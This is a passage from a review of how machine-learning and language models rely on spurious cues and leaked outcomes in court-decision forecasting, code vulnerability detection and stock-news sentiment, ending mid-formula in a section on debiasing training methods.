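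Changes like these seem to have been rare. In Chen and colleagues' table of results, masking a function word such as "the" changed 0.22 per cent of Legal-BERT's predictions, and masking any single word changed 0.34 per cent. They write, however, that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.4 per cent of the model's judgments on the same task, and they do not explain the difference.

Chen's group also found that the words with the most influence on the predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words. These are the most common items in almost any English text, so they would also dominate a list of words chosen at random. The frequencies of the influential words closely matched those in the training data. The two examples show that Legal-BERT could rely on a meaningless token, but the other results do not establish that it usually did.

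### Current language models and new cases

Newer language models are harder to test because their pretraining data may include a case's outcome, and telling them to ignore later events does not reproduce real forecasting, according to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data are also unreliable, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as a safer cutoff.

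*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025, after all four models had been released. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions, not from analysis of the particular case.

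The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Political prominence may have acted as a spurious cue. Prominent cases often split conservative and liberal justices, but the justices may still agree on the legal question. A justice's ideology is a reasonable basis for predicting a vote, but it is little help to a lawyer choosing which argument to make.

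Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The model's accuracy on 22 cases was 82 per cent with a basic prompt and 77 per cent with either of two more detailed ones. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77 per cent, which is one correct answer fewer than the model's best result.

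GPT-5.4 did no better than this even though it had information from after the decision. Its input included the facts as the judgment presented them and a list of the precedents the Court cited in its reasoning. About half of the cases could also have been in its training data, since they came out before its stated cutoff. Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because they had found in earlier trials that models memorised well-known ones. The result suggests that a prompted model does not always benefit from leakage, but 22 cases are too few to be sure.

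GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave too much weight to the findings of national courts. In a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, it emphasised a lower court's finding that withholding them was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. Three law students rated how thorough the model's written reasoning was, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether its predictions were correct.

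### Forecasts from earlier documents

The most direct remedy for leakage is to train and test models only on documents that existed before the decision. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) did this for the US Supreme Court by fine-tuning a language model on briefs, lower-court rulings and transcripts of oral argument. It also left out the date of each decision, which earlier forecasting models had used. A long delay between argument and decision can be a sign that the justices are divided, but when the argument ends, nobody yet knows how long the delay will be.

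In the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 82 per cent of cases and 74 per cent of individual votes. A website that combines human forecasts got 76 per cent of cases and 80 per cent of votes right. Recent terms have had only 50 to 60 cases, so the model's six-point lead on cases amounts to only about three cases.

There is much more data for ordinary civil disputes. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases in US state and federal courts. A language model extracted facts from each document, such as the type of claim and the status of any motions. A set of decision trees then estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

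Lera and colleagues took several precautions against leakage:

- They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date.
- When the model compared a case with similar ones, it used only those that had ended before the new case began.
- They trained the model on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the latest 20 per cent.

The forecasts were right for 61 per cent of the test documents, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only about one document in twenty had such a confident forecast. The strongest predictors were the results of similar earlier cases, which a lawyer would also consider. These scores cannot be compared directly with those for the Employment Tribunal because the measures, courts and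 outcomes differ.

Some leakage could remain, for example if lawyers mention an agreement in a filing shortly before the court records the settlement. If this were common, forecasts should become more certain towards the end of a case, but among cases of similar length they did not do so as the number of filings grew. More detailed information about the facts, judges and law firms improved the forecasts for fairly predictable cases but made little difference for the least predictable ones. Lera and colleagues could not tell whether those cases were uncertain because the law left the result open or because the parties knew things not in the court record.

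## Program code and the detection of security flaws

A fragment of program code may leave out facts that determine whether it is safe, just as a court's files may leave out facts that decided a dispute. Programmers divide code into functions, named blocks that other parts of a program can call. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as to crash the program or read secret data. In most studies of machine learning for finding vulnerabilities, researchers give the model a single function and ask whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found this set-up in 88 per cent of 81 papers from leading journals and conferences.

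### Labels from security patches

The training datasets are too large for experts to label by hand, so the labels come from patches. When developers fix a vulnerability, the project's history records which functions they changed. Dataset builders label the old version of each changed function "vulnerable" and treat other functions as safe.

However, a patch often changes functions that had no flaw. For example, if a fix requires a function to receive the size of a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) as an extra input, the developers must edit every function that calls it, and all of those get the label "vulnerable" too. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions with this label from each of three popular datasets. Only 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul contained the flaw. Devign's builders had found patches by searching developers' messages for security-related words,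 and this caused about half of the wrong labels in its sample.

### What a single function leaves out

Even a correct label may be impossible to work out from the function alone. One example in DiverseVul, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, is a function that divides the size of its input by a number called "num_splits", which its caller supplies. If that number is zero, the program crashes. There is no vulnerability if every caller checks the number first, but the function's own code is the same whether they do or not.

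All 151 of the truly vulnerable functions in the sample depended on outside code like this. Risse's team also tried to construct a setting in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. They concluded that for more than 90 per cent of functions, nobody could tell whether the function was vulnerable without seeing more of the program.

This standard is strict because it demands certainty. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks it first, and a detector can legitimately use that difference to estimate the probability of a flaw. Risse and colleagues go too far when they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good scores. They acknowledge elsewhere that they did not prove that the detectors rely on these correlations.

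### A classifier that sees only word counts

The team also trained a set of decision trees on nothing but how often each word occurred in a function, much as the phrase-counting classifier in the previous section ignored most of a judgment's structure. Word counts do not record whether a check comes before a division or after it. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Word counts | Best published detector | Flagging every function |
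|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The last column can be calculated from the second, because a program that flags every function as vulnerable has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of functions that are vulnerable.

The three results mean different things. On BigVul, a classifier based on word counts scores 0.86, close to the best detector, although fewer than one function in twenty is labelled "vulnerable". Some words are fair evidence of a flaw, such as the name of a C function known to be unsafe, but they seem unlikely to account for such a high score. Duplicates might contribute, since an earlier audit found many repeated functions in such datasets, and a classifier can recognise a function it has already seen from its words.

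On Devign, the F1 score is a poor measure, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores higher than word counts and nearly as high as the best detector. Accuracy is more informative. Word counts reach 63 per cent and the best detector 68, compared with 52 for always answering "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the detector that scored 0.48 must have found some other pattern, which could also be spurious.

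### Removing the flaw

A more direct test is to repair the flaw and see whether the detector's output changes. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) applied this test to five detectors in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* One of them, LineVul, is a language model based on BERT. The others use different kinds of neural network, most of which represent a program as a graph of connected statements. The team trained all five on SARD, a collection of C and C++ programs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and covered ten types of flaw.

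One SARD program reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies in ten whole numbers, which typically take up 40 bytes. The extra data overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Das and colleagues edited such programs in two ways. Some edits kept the flaw, for example by reserving one byte less, and others removed it, by reserving enough memory or copying less data. A detector that based its answers on the flaw would give the same answer after the first kind of edit and a different one after the second.

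The detectors changed their answer after only about 2 per cent of the edits that kept the flaw, but they still answered "vulnerable" after about 84 per cent of the edits that removed it. LineVul never changed its answer after a repair for any of the ten types. The detectors' training data included repaired programs, so they may have learned what SARD's repairs look like and failed to recognise different repairs that worked equally well.

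Das and colleagues also found a likely spurious cue in 326 source files, where SARD's creators had "fixed" a flaw by adding a condition that can never be true, such as 5 being different from 5. Real developers have little reason to write this. When the team added a similar condition to flawed programs without changing the flaw, the recall of two graph-based detectors fell by 29 and 21 percentage points. These detectors had probably learned to associate impossible conditions with safe code. When the team replaced variable and function names with neutral ones, LineVul's precision fell by 68 points while its recall hardly changed, so it was flagging far more safe code than before.

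### Paired and unpaired tests

Such edits are easiest to make in small, artificial programs. For real software, developers have already made them, because every patch provides a flawed function and a corrected version that is often nearly identical. A *paired test* includes both versions. If a test instead compares vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones, a detector can do well by learning what kind of code tends to have vulnerabilities, such as code that handles memory. Patched functions are the minority examples because they look like vulnerable code but are safe.

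Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, compared the two kinds of test. They built two collections from the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, drawn from three datasets, adding 19,418 patched versions to one and 19,418 unrelated safe functions to the other. They then fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each collection. They trained some versions to give only a verdict and others to reason first, using explanations written by a stronger model that had been given the correct answer.

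The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the recall minus the false positive rate, which is zero for a detector that flags flawed and safe functions at the same rate.

| Training data | Reasoning | Test | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | No | Unpaired | 85% | 24% | 61 |
| Unpaired | No | Paired | 97% | 94% | 3 |
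| Unpaired | Yes | Paired | 69% | 65% | 5 |
| Paired | No | Paired | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Paired | Yes | Paired | 60% | 54% | 6 |

The first two rows describe the same model. It separated vulnerable functions from unrelated code fairly well, but flagged 94 per cent of functions whose flaw the developers had already fixed. The published rates imply that about 57 per cent of the functions in the paired test were vulnerable, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 score of 0.73, slightly above the model's 0.72.

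Huang and colleagues say that training with explicit reasoning cut the false positive rate from 94 to 65 per cent. Recall fell almost as much, however, so the model had mostly become less likely to flag any code, flawed or not. Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to changes that do not affect how a program runs, such as renaming a function or adding spaces and comments. These changes lowered F1 scores by 4 to 7 points without reasoning and mostly by about 1 point or less with it.

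The recall figures in the table cast some doubt on the 94 per cent. The paired and unpaired collections contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model's recall should be about the same on both tests, but it rose from 85 per cent on the unpaired test to 97 per cent on the paired one, possibly because the team divided the two collections into training and test parts separately. Many vulnerable functions in the paired test would then have been in the unpaired training data, and the model could have recognised functions it had memorised and mistaken the patched versions for them. The paper does not include enough detail to confirm this. The test in the fourth row does not have this problem, because the team kept both versions of each function in the same part, and the model still did poorly.

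Wrong labels also lower the scores on a paired test. If a patch changed a function that never had a flaw, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and be marked wrong on one of them. If a third of the pairs were like this, its accuracy would be about 83 per cent, well above the 58 per cent that Llama reached after paired training. Wrong labels therefore cannot fully explain Llama's low score.

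### Flaws in the Linux kernel

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) used cleaner labels. They collected 417 fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security. This left 834 samples, half flawed and half patched. When a flaw involved several functions or files, the sample included the relevant parts of each.

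The team tested eight existing models and 15 fine-tuned variants, made by training three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. CodeLlama, a Meta model that the team had not fine-tuned, scored highest at 52.1 per cent, where random guessing would score 50. The best fine-tuned variant scored 50.4 per cent. With 23 models tested, a top score two points above random guessing could easily be due to chance.

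Two models with average accuracy near 50 per cent had strong biases in opposite directions. On the samples from before 2025, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged 96 per cent of the flawed code but cleared only 5 per cent of the patched code, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6 per cent of the flawed code and cleared 94 per cent of the patched code. Declining to answer counted as an error. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 12 to as much as 50 per cent after fine-tuning, mostly because it had started to answer.

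In Zibaeirad and Vieira's tests, Llama 3.1 flagged 31 per cent of the flawed code before fine-tuning, 1 per cent after training on one dataset and 90 per cent after training on another. This large change seems to contradict their conclusion that a model's original bias is stable and resists fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not make the model better at telling flawed code from patched code.

Showing the models more code was not enough either. In one kernel flaw, a file marks a shared piece of memory as in use, which looks correct. A reader needs a second file to see that the mark can only be true or false, so it cannot count several users at once, and the kernel may release memory that one of them still needs. Yet on samples that spanned several functions or files, the fine-tuned and original models scored within about two points of their usual accuracy.

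### From C to Java and Python

A company may want to check Java code but have labelled examples only in C. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on Juliet, a NIST collection of artificial C and C++ programs. Juliet's flawed functions have names containing "bad", and its safe ones have names containing "good". The team replaced these names before training, which removed an obvious cue. It then tested the models on 2,740 Java samples, 1,325 of them safe. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were:

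| Training on C and C++ | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 76% | 0.65 |
| About 3,100 examples | 95% | 87% | 0.69 |
| About 70,700 examples | 100% | 100% | 0.68 |

After the longest training, the model flagged every Java sample as vulnerable, including the safe ones. Yet its F1 score was higher than before training, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model had improved.

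Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to words and idioms that the model had learned as signs of a vulnerability in C. To test this, they gave the model trained on 3,100 examples the same Java programs as syntax trees, which set out a program's grammatical structure. A syntax tree contains many of the same names as the code but in a very different arrangement. The false positive rate fell from 87 to 58 per cent on the Java programs and from 86 to 55 per cent on Python programs. The model without fine-tuning flagged nearly every safe program in tree form, so the drop was not because trees are easier to judge.

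The experiment shows that many of the false alarms depended on how the code was laid out, but it is weaker evidence about the role of particular words. Recall on the Java programs also fell, from 95 to 72 per cent, and the team found that the overlap in vocabulary between the languages did not predict for which types of flaw the results would improve. Fine-tuning had also made the model flag much more code for types of flaw that were absent from its training data. For insecure web cookies, the false positive rate rose from 0 to 81 per cent. A greater general tendency to answer "vulnerable" would explain that rise better than a cue learned from C.

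Training on syntax trees did not help. The model flagged 99.5 per cent of the safe Java programs when they were also given as syntax trees, perhaps because it had learned new cues from the trees.

### Counterfactual training pairs

If detectors ignore small changes that matter, an obvious remedy is to train them on such changes. A *counterfactual pair* consists of an example and a minimally edited version with the opposite label. For instance, a function that sends a network command with a fixed, harmless value becomes vulnerable if it sends unchecked user input instead. The two versions share most incidental features, and the shared features cannot predict which version is vulnerable.

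Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, tested training on edited code for one type of flaw, the failure to check input properly. They asked GPT-4o-mini to edit 13,778 real functions so that each safe one became vulnerable and each vulnerable one became safe. They trained a graph network, not a language model, on different mixtures of real and edited functions. The test set contained both versions of each function.

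| Share of real functions in training | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 98% | 94% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 0% | 80% | 42% |

The improvement is very large, but the test has a serious weakness. Of the 13,778 vulnerable examples, only 429 were real functions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other 97 per cent, while nearly all the safe examples were real. If the test set had the same proportions, a detector that labelled code vulnerable whenever it recognised GPT-4o-mini's editing style would also get about 97 per cent right. Two of the vulnerable examples printed in the paper contain a comment noting the vulnerability, though the conversion to graphs may have discarded these comments.

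As a precaution, Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer examples in training so that each label had the intended mixture of real and edited functions. But a network can memorise a few hundred repeated functions and still rely on editing style for the thousands of others. The paper does not give separate results for the real vulnerable functions in the test set, which would help to show whether this happened.

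Patches are in effect counterfactual pairs made by developers, so Llama's results after paired training are a useful comparison. That training widened the gap between recall and false positive rate from 3 points to only 10. Real patches are subtler than GPT-4o-mini's edits, cover many types of flaw and have less reliable labels, so counterfactual pairs could still be worthwhile with better data. But *VISION*'s success on its own test is not good evidence that such pairs would fix a language model that checks real software.

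### Detectors with access to the whole program

The language models in these studies were small or came from 2025 or earlier, and they had to judge a fragment of code without tools, so the results do not show how well AI can find security flaws in general. Zibaeirad and Vieira state that their conclusions do not cover models that use tools or work as agents. The studies did not test the strongest general models of 2026, which can do both.

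A model with access to the whole program could look up every place that calls the TensorFlow Lite function and check whether "num_splits" can be zero there. It could also write an input and run the program to see whether it crashes. Risse and colleagues recommend asking for a test case that demonstrates the attack instead of a yes-or-no label. A model might still choose where to look because of a spurious cue, such as a suspicious name, and so overlook flaws elsewhere. But a false alarm would be much easier to catch, because the model would have no working attack to present.

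## Financial news and the names of companies

Investors and researchers ask language models whether a news headline is good or bad for a company's share price, and use the answers to forecast returns. But a headline, like a single function from a program, often contains too little information to tell. The model can then rely on the company's name instead, much as the models in the surname experiment guessed facts about strangers.

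A company's name can distort the model's reading of a headline because the model associates the name with other text about the firm, such as text that gives it a reputation for growth. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call this the *distraction effect*. The name may also cause *lookahead bias*, in which the model recalls what happened after the headline appeared because later articles were in its training data. This resembles the outcome leakage in tribunal judgments, except that the outcome is in the model's weights rather than its input.

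Distraction can cause errors whenever someone uses the model. Lookahead bias affects *backtests*, which try out a trading method on past data. It makes backtest results look better than real forecasts will be, because a model making a real forecast cannot have trained on news that has not yet been published.

### An invented headline

Suppose a newspaper in 2019 prints the headline "Halden Motors appoints new finance director". The next day this imaginary company admits to errors in its accounts, and its shares fall 12 per cent. Years later, a researcher asks a model to score the headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. A trading method based on these scores buys the shares after a +1 and sells them short (sells borrowed shares to profit from a fall) after a −1.

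| What the model sees and knows | Score | Trade | Result in the backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name hidden | 0 | None | 0% |
| Name shown, and the model knows Halden's good reputation | +1 | Buy | −12% |
| Name shown, and the model has read about the fall | −1 | Sell short | +12% |

The headline supports only a score of 0. The score of −1 misreads it as badly as +1 does, although it earns 12 per cent, and a model used in 2019 could not have earned that profit. If the two misreadings were equally common, the average return would be zero, the same as with the name hidden. Comparing returns with and without names therefore measures only the two effects combined.

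### Headlines with the names removed

Glasserman and Lin made this comparison with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021. They used 129,431 headlines collected from the web, covering 6,723 companies, and 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 large American companies. A program replaced each company's name and best-known products with "Blahblahblah". The trading method held shares for about a day. Its average daily returns, ignoring trading costs, were as follows in basis points (hundredths of a per cent):

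| Headlines | Period | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Only the second row shows a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the first period, knowledge of what came next should have raised returns when names were shown, but those returns were lower. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the distraction effect was harmful and larger than lookahead bias.

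Their "distraction" covers everything except knowledge of the price move right after the headline, so it can include knowledge of later events. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars. GPT-3.5 judged the news good for Allergan when the name was hidden and bad when it was shown. Allergan's shares rose 6 per cent at first, but fell 15 per cent when the deal collapsed six months later. If the model was recalling the collapse, no model could have made the same error at the time. A backtest can therefore contain errors that would not occur in real use.

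The results for the Thomson Reuters headlines suggest that company names did harm by making GPT-3.5 more willing to give a verdict. In the first period, it judged 33 per cent of headlines good or bad with the name shown and 26 per cent with it hidden. The verdicts matched the direction of the next price move about half the time in both cases, so showing the name did not make them less accurate. Trades based on verdicts the model gave only because it saw the name earned about 4 basis points on average, compared with about 15 where it gave the same verdict either way.

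The web headlines do not fit this account. GPT-3.5 misjudged 39 per cent of them when the company's name was hidden and 18 per cent when it was shown. These error rates are hard to reconcile with the higher returns when names were hidden. The Thomson Reuters results are the better evidence.

### Larger companies

A model should learn more associations for companies that appear more often in its training data. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 American companies between 1980 and 2022. When a company's market value was ten times as high, the odds that Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answered correctly were about 2.7 times as high, but the odds that it gave a figure wrong by 10 per cent or more were also about a fifth higher.

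GPT-3.5 was also more likely to judge headlines favourable or unfavourable when they were about large companies. Among web headlines published after its training data ended, the companies it judged favourably had an average market value of 46 billion dollars and those it judged unfavourably 70 billion, compared with 32 billion for the rest. Distraction can explain this difference, but lookahead bias cannot, because the headlines are newer than the training data. Another possible explanation is that headlines about large companies contain more important news.

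### Errors in forecasts of new events

Tests on text newer than the training data give the best evidence about errors in real forecasts, and so far that evidence is mixed. In Glasserman and Lin's second period, hiding company names seemed to help with the Thomson Reuters headlines and hurt with the web headlines, but chance could explain either result.

A company's name can also be useful evidence. An annual profit of 10 million dollars would be terrible for Apple but very good for a company that had never made a profit. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much information is lost when such details are hidden. They used 7,382 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, all from after the models' training data ended. They had GPT-4o mini rate how positive each call was, then compared the ratings with the share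 price's move on the day of the call.

When the model rated the full text, its ratings and some standard financial measures together explained 13.2 per cent of the variation in returns. The figure fell to 12.4 per cent when a program hid names, numbers, dates and places. For GPT-4o, a larger model, it fell from 13.1 to 10.8 per cent. Numbers and the names of companies and people mattered most, and places hardly mattered. The loss was similar with 52,716 news headlines.

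These results don't directly contradict Glasserman and Lin's, because Wu's group removed much more than company names and used returns from the same day. A rating can match the market's immediate reaction without helping to forecast the next day's return. The results do show that removing identifiers has a drawback. After the removal, GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 57 per cent of the transcripts, or 19 per cent when a language model had done the removing.

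A different risk is that a model recognises the company and largely ignores the news. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two language models, from 2019 and 2025, to turn each month's text about American healthcare companies into numbers. A simpler model then ranked the companies by expected return. When they shuffled each company's texts between months, the rankings predicted returns about as well as before. In a test of the older model, they shuffled texts between companies, and the twelve-month ranking no longer predicted returns.

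The rankings therefore seem to depend mostly on lasting features of a company's coverage, which could include its name, size and line of business. Fu and colleagues, who work at an investment firm, did not test names separately. The predictions were weak, with a correlation of about 0.04 at twelve months after adjusting for price and trading volume. The text covered only companies still listed in 2026.

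### Measuring lookahead bias

To measure what a model remembers, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked it about a company and a date without giving it any news. The model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, whose training data ended in December 2023. It had to answer whether the shares went "up" or "down" that day, or "unknown" if it did not recall. The measure, called lookahead propensity, is

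P(up) + P(down).

In July 2020 the American government announced a large loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318 per cent the next day. Given only Kodak's name and that date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

The team then had the model judge 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad. They estimated how much the next day's return rose with each step up this scale:

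rise in return = 0.141% + 0.162% × lookahead propensity.

The verdicts were more than twice as predictive when the model had high confidence in its recall of the outcome (0.303 per cent) as when it recalled nothing (0.141 per cent). The model's recall also predicted returns when no headline was given, but only in the half of cases with the higher propensity.

This is good evidence that memory can inflate a backtest, but the size of the effect is less certain. A model probably remembers dramatic days best, and on those days even a reading of the news that didn't rely on memory might be followed by larger price moves. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect of propensity in 2024, after the training data ended, but propensity was then below 0.0001 in every case, so there was almost no variation to estimate an effect from.

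The verdicts themselves still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.44 per cent per step, compared with an average of 0.21 per cent in the earlier period. Lookahead bias therefore did not explain all of the model's apparent skill. Wu's group found little sign of the bias in its own task, where the ratings were slightly more closely related to returns after the training data ended than before.

### Models trained up to a date

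The surest way to prevent lookahead bias is to use a model that was not trained on text from the period it must forecast. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The examples used to teach each model to follow instructions also came from text available by its cutoff, since ordinary examples could have contained later knowledge.

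The team tested the models on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the test without lookahead, the model with the previous year's cutoff judged each year's headlines. In the other test, the 2024 model judged them all. The *Sharpe ratio* in the table is the average return divided by the variability of returns:

| Measure | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in next-day return for a typical improvement in the verdict (one standard deviation) | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
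| Sharpe ratio of the trading method | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Lookahead thus raised apparent performance by about 15 per cent, and most of the performance remained without it. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, but this measures the predictive value of the differences between the two sets of verdicts, not the gap between the two tests. Some of that gap could also exist because the 2024 model is slightly better at language tasks in general.

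A training cutoff does not prevent distraction. A model trained on text up to 2018 has still learned what reputation a company had in 2018, and this may influence its output for a headline from 2019. Training a separate model for every year is also expensive, and the existing ones are far smaller than the models investors could use today.

### A correction at the time of use

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, correct an existing model's answers without retraining it. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data, and the other contains only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out what the model remembers. The method then combines the scores that the model gives each possible next token:

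corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when it is given the data, which gives "buy" a probability of 73 per cent if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores them at 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, and the probability of "buy" falls to 50 per cent.

The strength α rises when the model is more confident about one date than it usually is about that company. If the model is equally confident on all dates, α stays low, because the confidence probably reflects general associations with the company's name. FinCAD is therefore designed to counter lookahead bias while leaving most of the name's other associations in place.

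In backtests for 2010 to 2020, the correction lowered the final value of investments chosen by Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by an average of 45 per cent for five very large companies and by 0.9 per cent for one small company. This fits the idea that models remember more about large firms, but a correction that made the model trade badly could also lower returns. Results for the large companies in 2025, after the training data ended, hardly changed, but this is weak evidence against general damage because α was usually zero by then. Better evidence is that the model's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge barely changed under a fixed correction.

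Li and colleagues also checked whether backtests ranked eleven models in the same order as their results in 2025. The average rank correlation was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD, but only 0.55 when the researchers hid the names. This comparison used a single fund that tracks large American companies, and the models received summaries of past prices, not news. It is therefore evidence about using backtests to choose between models, and does not show whether FinCAD would improve how a model reads a headline.

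## Training and data methods meant to prevent reliance on spurious cues

Earlier sections described remedies for particular tasks, such as better prompts and backdoor adjustment for clinical notes, masked phrases for tribunal judgments and counterfactual pairs for program code. More general methods change the balance of the training data, the training objective, or the model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing a text).

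### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor way to judge these methods, because a model can score well on average while failing on nearly every minority example. Researchers therefore sort the test examples into groups by right answer and by whether the cue is present. The accuracy in the group where the model does worst is its *worst-group accuracy*. Suppose that a model looks for drug use in 1,000 notes and relies partly on mentions of drinking:

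| Group | Notes | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, drinking mentioned | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Drug use, no drinking mentioned | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No drug use, drinking mentioned | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| No drug use, no drinking mentioned | 750 | 735 | 98% |
| All notes | 1,000 | 942 | 94% |

In this example, average accuracy is 94 per cent, but worst-group accuracy is 30 per cent. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that ordinary training minimises the average loss, so large groups influence the model more than small ones. The two minority groups here contain only 5 per cent of the notes.

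Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone already knows the cue and has labelled the examples for it. The worst group is also often small, which makes the score sensitive to single answers. Here, one more correct answer among the 30 notes would raise it by about 3 points.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to make the groups count equally. A developer can drop or duplicate examples until the groups are the same size, or multiply each example's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups.

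In an example from the section on training, a cue was right in 90 per cent of cases and the core evidence in 80 per cent. When the groups are weighted equally, the cue agrees with the right answer only half the time, so using it no longer lowers the loss. The best predictor then follows the evidence and is right in 80 per cent of cases, whether or not the cue still holds. Compared with following the cue, this is 30 points better where the cue has become uninformative and 10 points worse where nothing has changed.

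Reweighting works less well if a large network has memorised the exceptions, because their loss is then almost zero. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 notes with 20 exceptions, each exception would get 49 times the weight of any other note, but its weighted loss would still be very small.

*UNMASK* (2026) compares several remedies on MNLI, the collection of inference problems in which words such as "not" are a cue for contradiction. The six groups combine the three possible answers with the presence or absence of a negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, averaged over three training runs:

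| Method | How it works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average loss | 62% | 71% |
| Just train twice | Trains again with more weight on examples the first model got wrong | 62% | 70% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains only the final layer, on balanced data | 38% | 71% |
| Product of experts | Trains the model alongside a second one that knows only the cue | 71% | 77% |
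| LEACE | Erases a labelled concept from the internal values | 35% | 71% |

Product of experts did best of these. During training, it scores the two models' combined prediction, so the main model gains little from repeating what the cue already predicts. The developer discards the second model after training. The 9-point gain for BERT is fairly convincing, but the 6-point gain for RoBERTa is less so because the scores varied by about 5 points between runs and the hardest group had only 87 sentence pairs.

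Two of the remedies made BERT much worse than ordinary training did. One likely reason for LEACE's result is that "not" changes a sentence's meaning as well as being a spurious cue, so erasing information about negation also removes some of the core evidence. This does not explain why RoBERTa was unaffected.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

Developers can fine-tune a language model with several objectives, and some may make it more prone to shortcuts than others. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three:

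- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of each model answer in the training data, token by token.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities.
- *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, and raises or lowers their probability accordingly. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

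The DPO loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p/p₀) for the preferred answer − ln(p/p₀) for the rejected answer]),

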